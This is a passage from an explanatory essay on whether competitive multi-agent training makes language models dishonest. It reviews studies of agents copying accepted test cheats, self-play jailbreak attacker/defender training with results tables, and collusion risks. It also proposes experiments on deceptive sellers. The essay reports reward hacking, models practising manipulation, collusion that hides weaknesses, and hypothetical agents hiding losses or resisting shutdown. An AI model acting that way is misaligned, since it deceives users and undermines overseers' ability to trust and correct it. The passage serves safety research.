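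Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but to only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The habit didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, another study that Vaid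 cites found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5.

These results suggest that replacing rivals with partners wouldn't make training with several agents safe. Some systems, such as AlphaEvolve, also store successful work and show it to the model later, so they could pass on a cheat that the grader accepted. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

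### When practice against an attacker makes a model safer

Some researchers use competition to try to make models safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites requests before the defender sees them. Half are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and the attacker tries to get these past the defender's safeguards. The rest are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious. It wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. A separate model judges the result.

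Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of contest would have a safe outcome under ideal conditions. Suppose a refusal always scores zero and harmful help scores below zero. If some prompt led to a negative score on average, the attacker would use it and the defender could do better by refusing, so the players would not be at a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, therefore, no prompt can get a response that the judge rates as harmful. The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium or that the judge is right. KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of attack and defence.

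The experiments compared two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained against a fixed collection of attacks and the other against an attacker that learned. Both were also trained on ordinary conversation.

| Test of harmful requests | Original model | Fixed attacks | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
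| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The figures give the percentage of disguised requests that led to harmful responses. Training against the learning attacker made the model safer on three of the four tests, with almost no difference on DAN. The model still complied with 96.9 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 98.8 per cent after training on fixed attacks. It remained far from secure, as an attack method that plans over several messages succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent for the original model.

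The attacker and defender were the same network, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to write attacks. But there is good reason to want an attacker that adapts. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, but when the defender also learned, no tactic made up more than 30 per cent.

The drawback is that the finished model has also practised manipulation. During training, the attacker earned reward for disguising its goal, and its reasoning was hidden from the defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the model's attacks against less secure models. They measured refusals and general ability, but not whether attack practice made the model more deceptive on other tasks. A developer could reduce this risk by training a separate attacker and never releasing it, but would then have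 to run two models.

Safety methods of this kind, like debate, can also fail when the AIs compete too little. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a risk for methods in which AIs check one another. If the attacker and defender found a way for both to do well without exposing real weaknesses, the developer would get reassuring results even though the model was unsafe.

### The missing comparison

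Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. In 2025 they described such questions as largely unanswered, and no controlled comparison at equal capability seems to have appeared since. El and Zou didn't include a non-competitive version in their main results, Vaid didn't train the agents, and Liu and colleagues tested only one kind of safety.

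*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it reports the results of training the same Qwen model under different rewards. The training used social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to exploit the other. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player then scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. But if each player's reward is the sum of both scores, cooperating always gives the higher reward. The sum is 6 instead of 5 when the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 when the other defects.

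The agents trained on the sum of the players' scores became cooperative, while those trained on their own scores tried to exploit others. A third method produced agents that cooperated with cooperative partners but defected against one that always defected. All of these agents trained with another player, so the difference came from the reward, not from the presence of another agent. The experiment doesn't show how an agent trained alone would behave.

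A proper comparison could start with Wei and colleagues' bug-planting models, since the versions trained with and without rivalry were almost equally good at coding. Researchers could give both versions the same tests of honesty and cooperation, and any consistent difference would be hard to attribute to ability.

They would also need to study contests over people, where the danger seems greatest. Starting from copies of one model, they could train four sellers:

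| | Learning rival | No rival |
|---|---|---|
| Customers choose after reading the pitch | Reward for outselling the rival | Reward for each sale |
| Customers report after using the product | Reward for more satisfied customers than the rival | Reward for each satisfied customer |

If rivalry is the main problem, the two sellers with rivals should become less honest than those without. If the problem is rewarding persuasion, the two sellers judged on their pitches should become less honest, with or without a rival. The customers would have to be simulated at first, and the simulation would need to record what each product was really like.

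The researchers should compare the sellers when they are equally good at selling, even if some took longer to reach that level. Otherwise, the better seller might deceive more just because it is more able to. All four should start from the same model, because models already differ in how often they cooperate. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents passed successful strategies on to later generations. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, while Gemini agents often fell below 60 per cent.

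The most important tests would check whether the model, in tasks unrelated to selling, reports a faulty test (as in Vaid's experiments), keeps an agreement when it would gain more by breaking it, and behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Small changes would be easy to miss. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in lying from 2 to 3 per cent, the researchers would need about 3,800 answers from each model. They would also have to repeat the training several times to make sure the difference wasn't a quirk of one run.

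### Which contests are worth avoiding?

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers can reasonably judge each contest's risk by how a model can win it. Contests for people's votes, money or attention are the most worrying, because misleading people is often the easiest way to win and the people harmed may never find out. El and Zou's results are uneven, but they are a reason not to reward a model for persuasion alone.

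A proposer that sets coding tasks is much less worrying. In Absolute Zero, it can gain by making the solver fail, but software runs the code, so nobody has to trust what the proposer writes. The worst it can easily do is write obscure puzzles. Wei and colleagues' bug-planting model learned a more dangerous skill, which was weakening tests so that they miss a fault. But it learned this even when it earned nothing for the solver's failures, so removing the rivalry wouldn't remove the danger.

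Competitive training on games such as Go and poker seems safe if the program can do nothing else. A general-purpose language model that learns to bluff might also bluff when talking to users, and developers should test for that before using such games in training. Competition is harder to avoid when training a model to negotiate, because negotiators have to deal with people who want different things. Developers could still reward agreements that both sides are happy with later, and penalise false statements even when they help to close a deal.

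Single-agent training can be more dangerous than competitive training. An agent that runs a shop for a year with profit as its reward can gain by misleading customers, hiding losses from the owner or resisting an early shutdown, even if it never trains against another learner. A model that competes to write difficult programming puzzles has far fewer ways to do harm.
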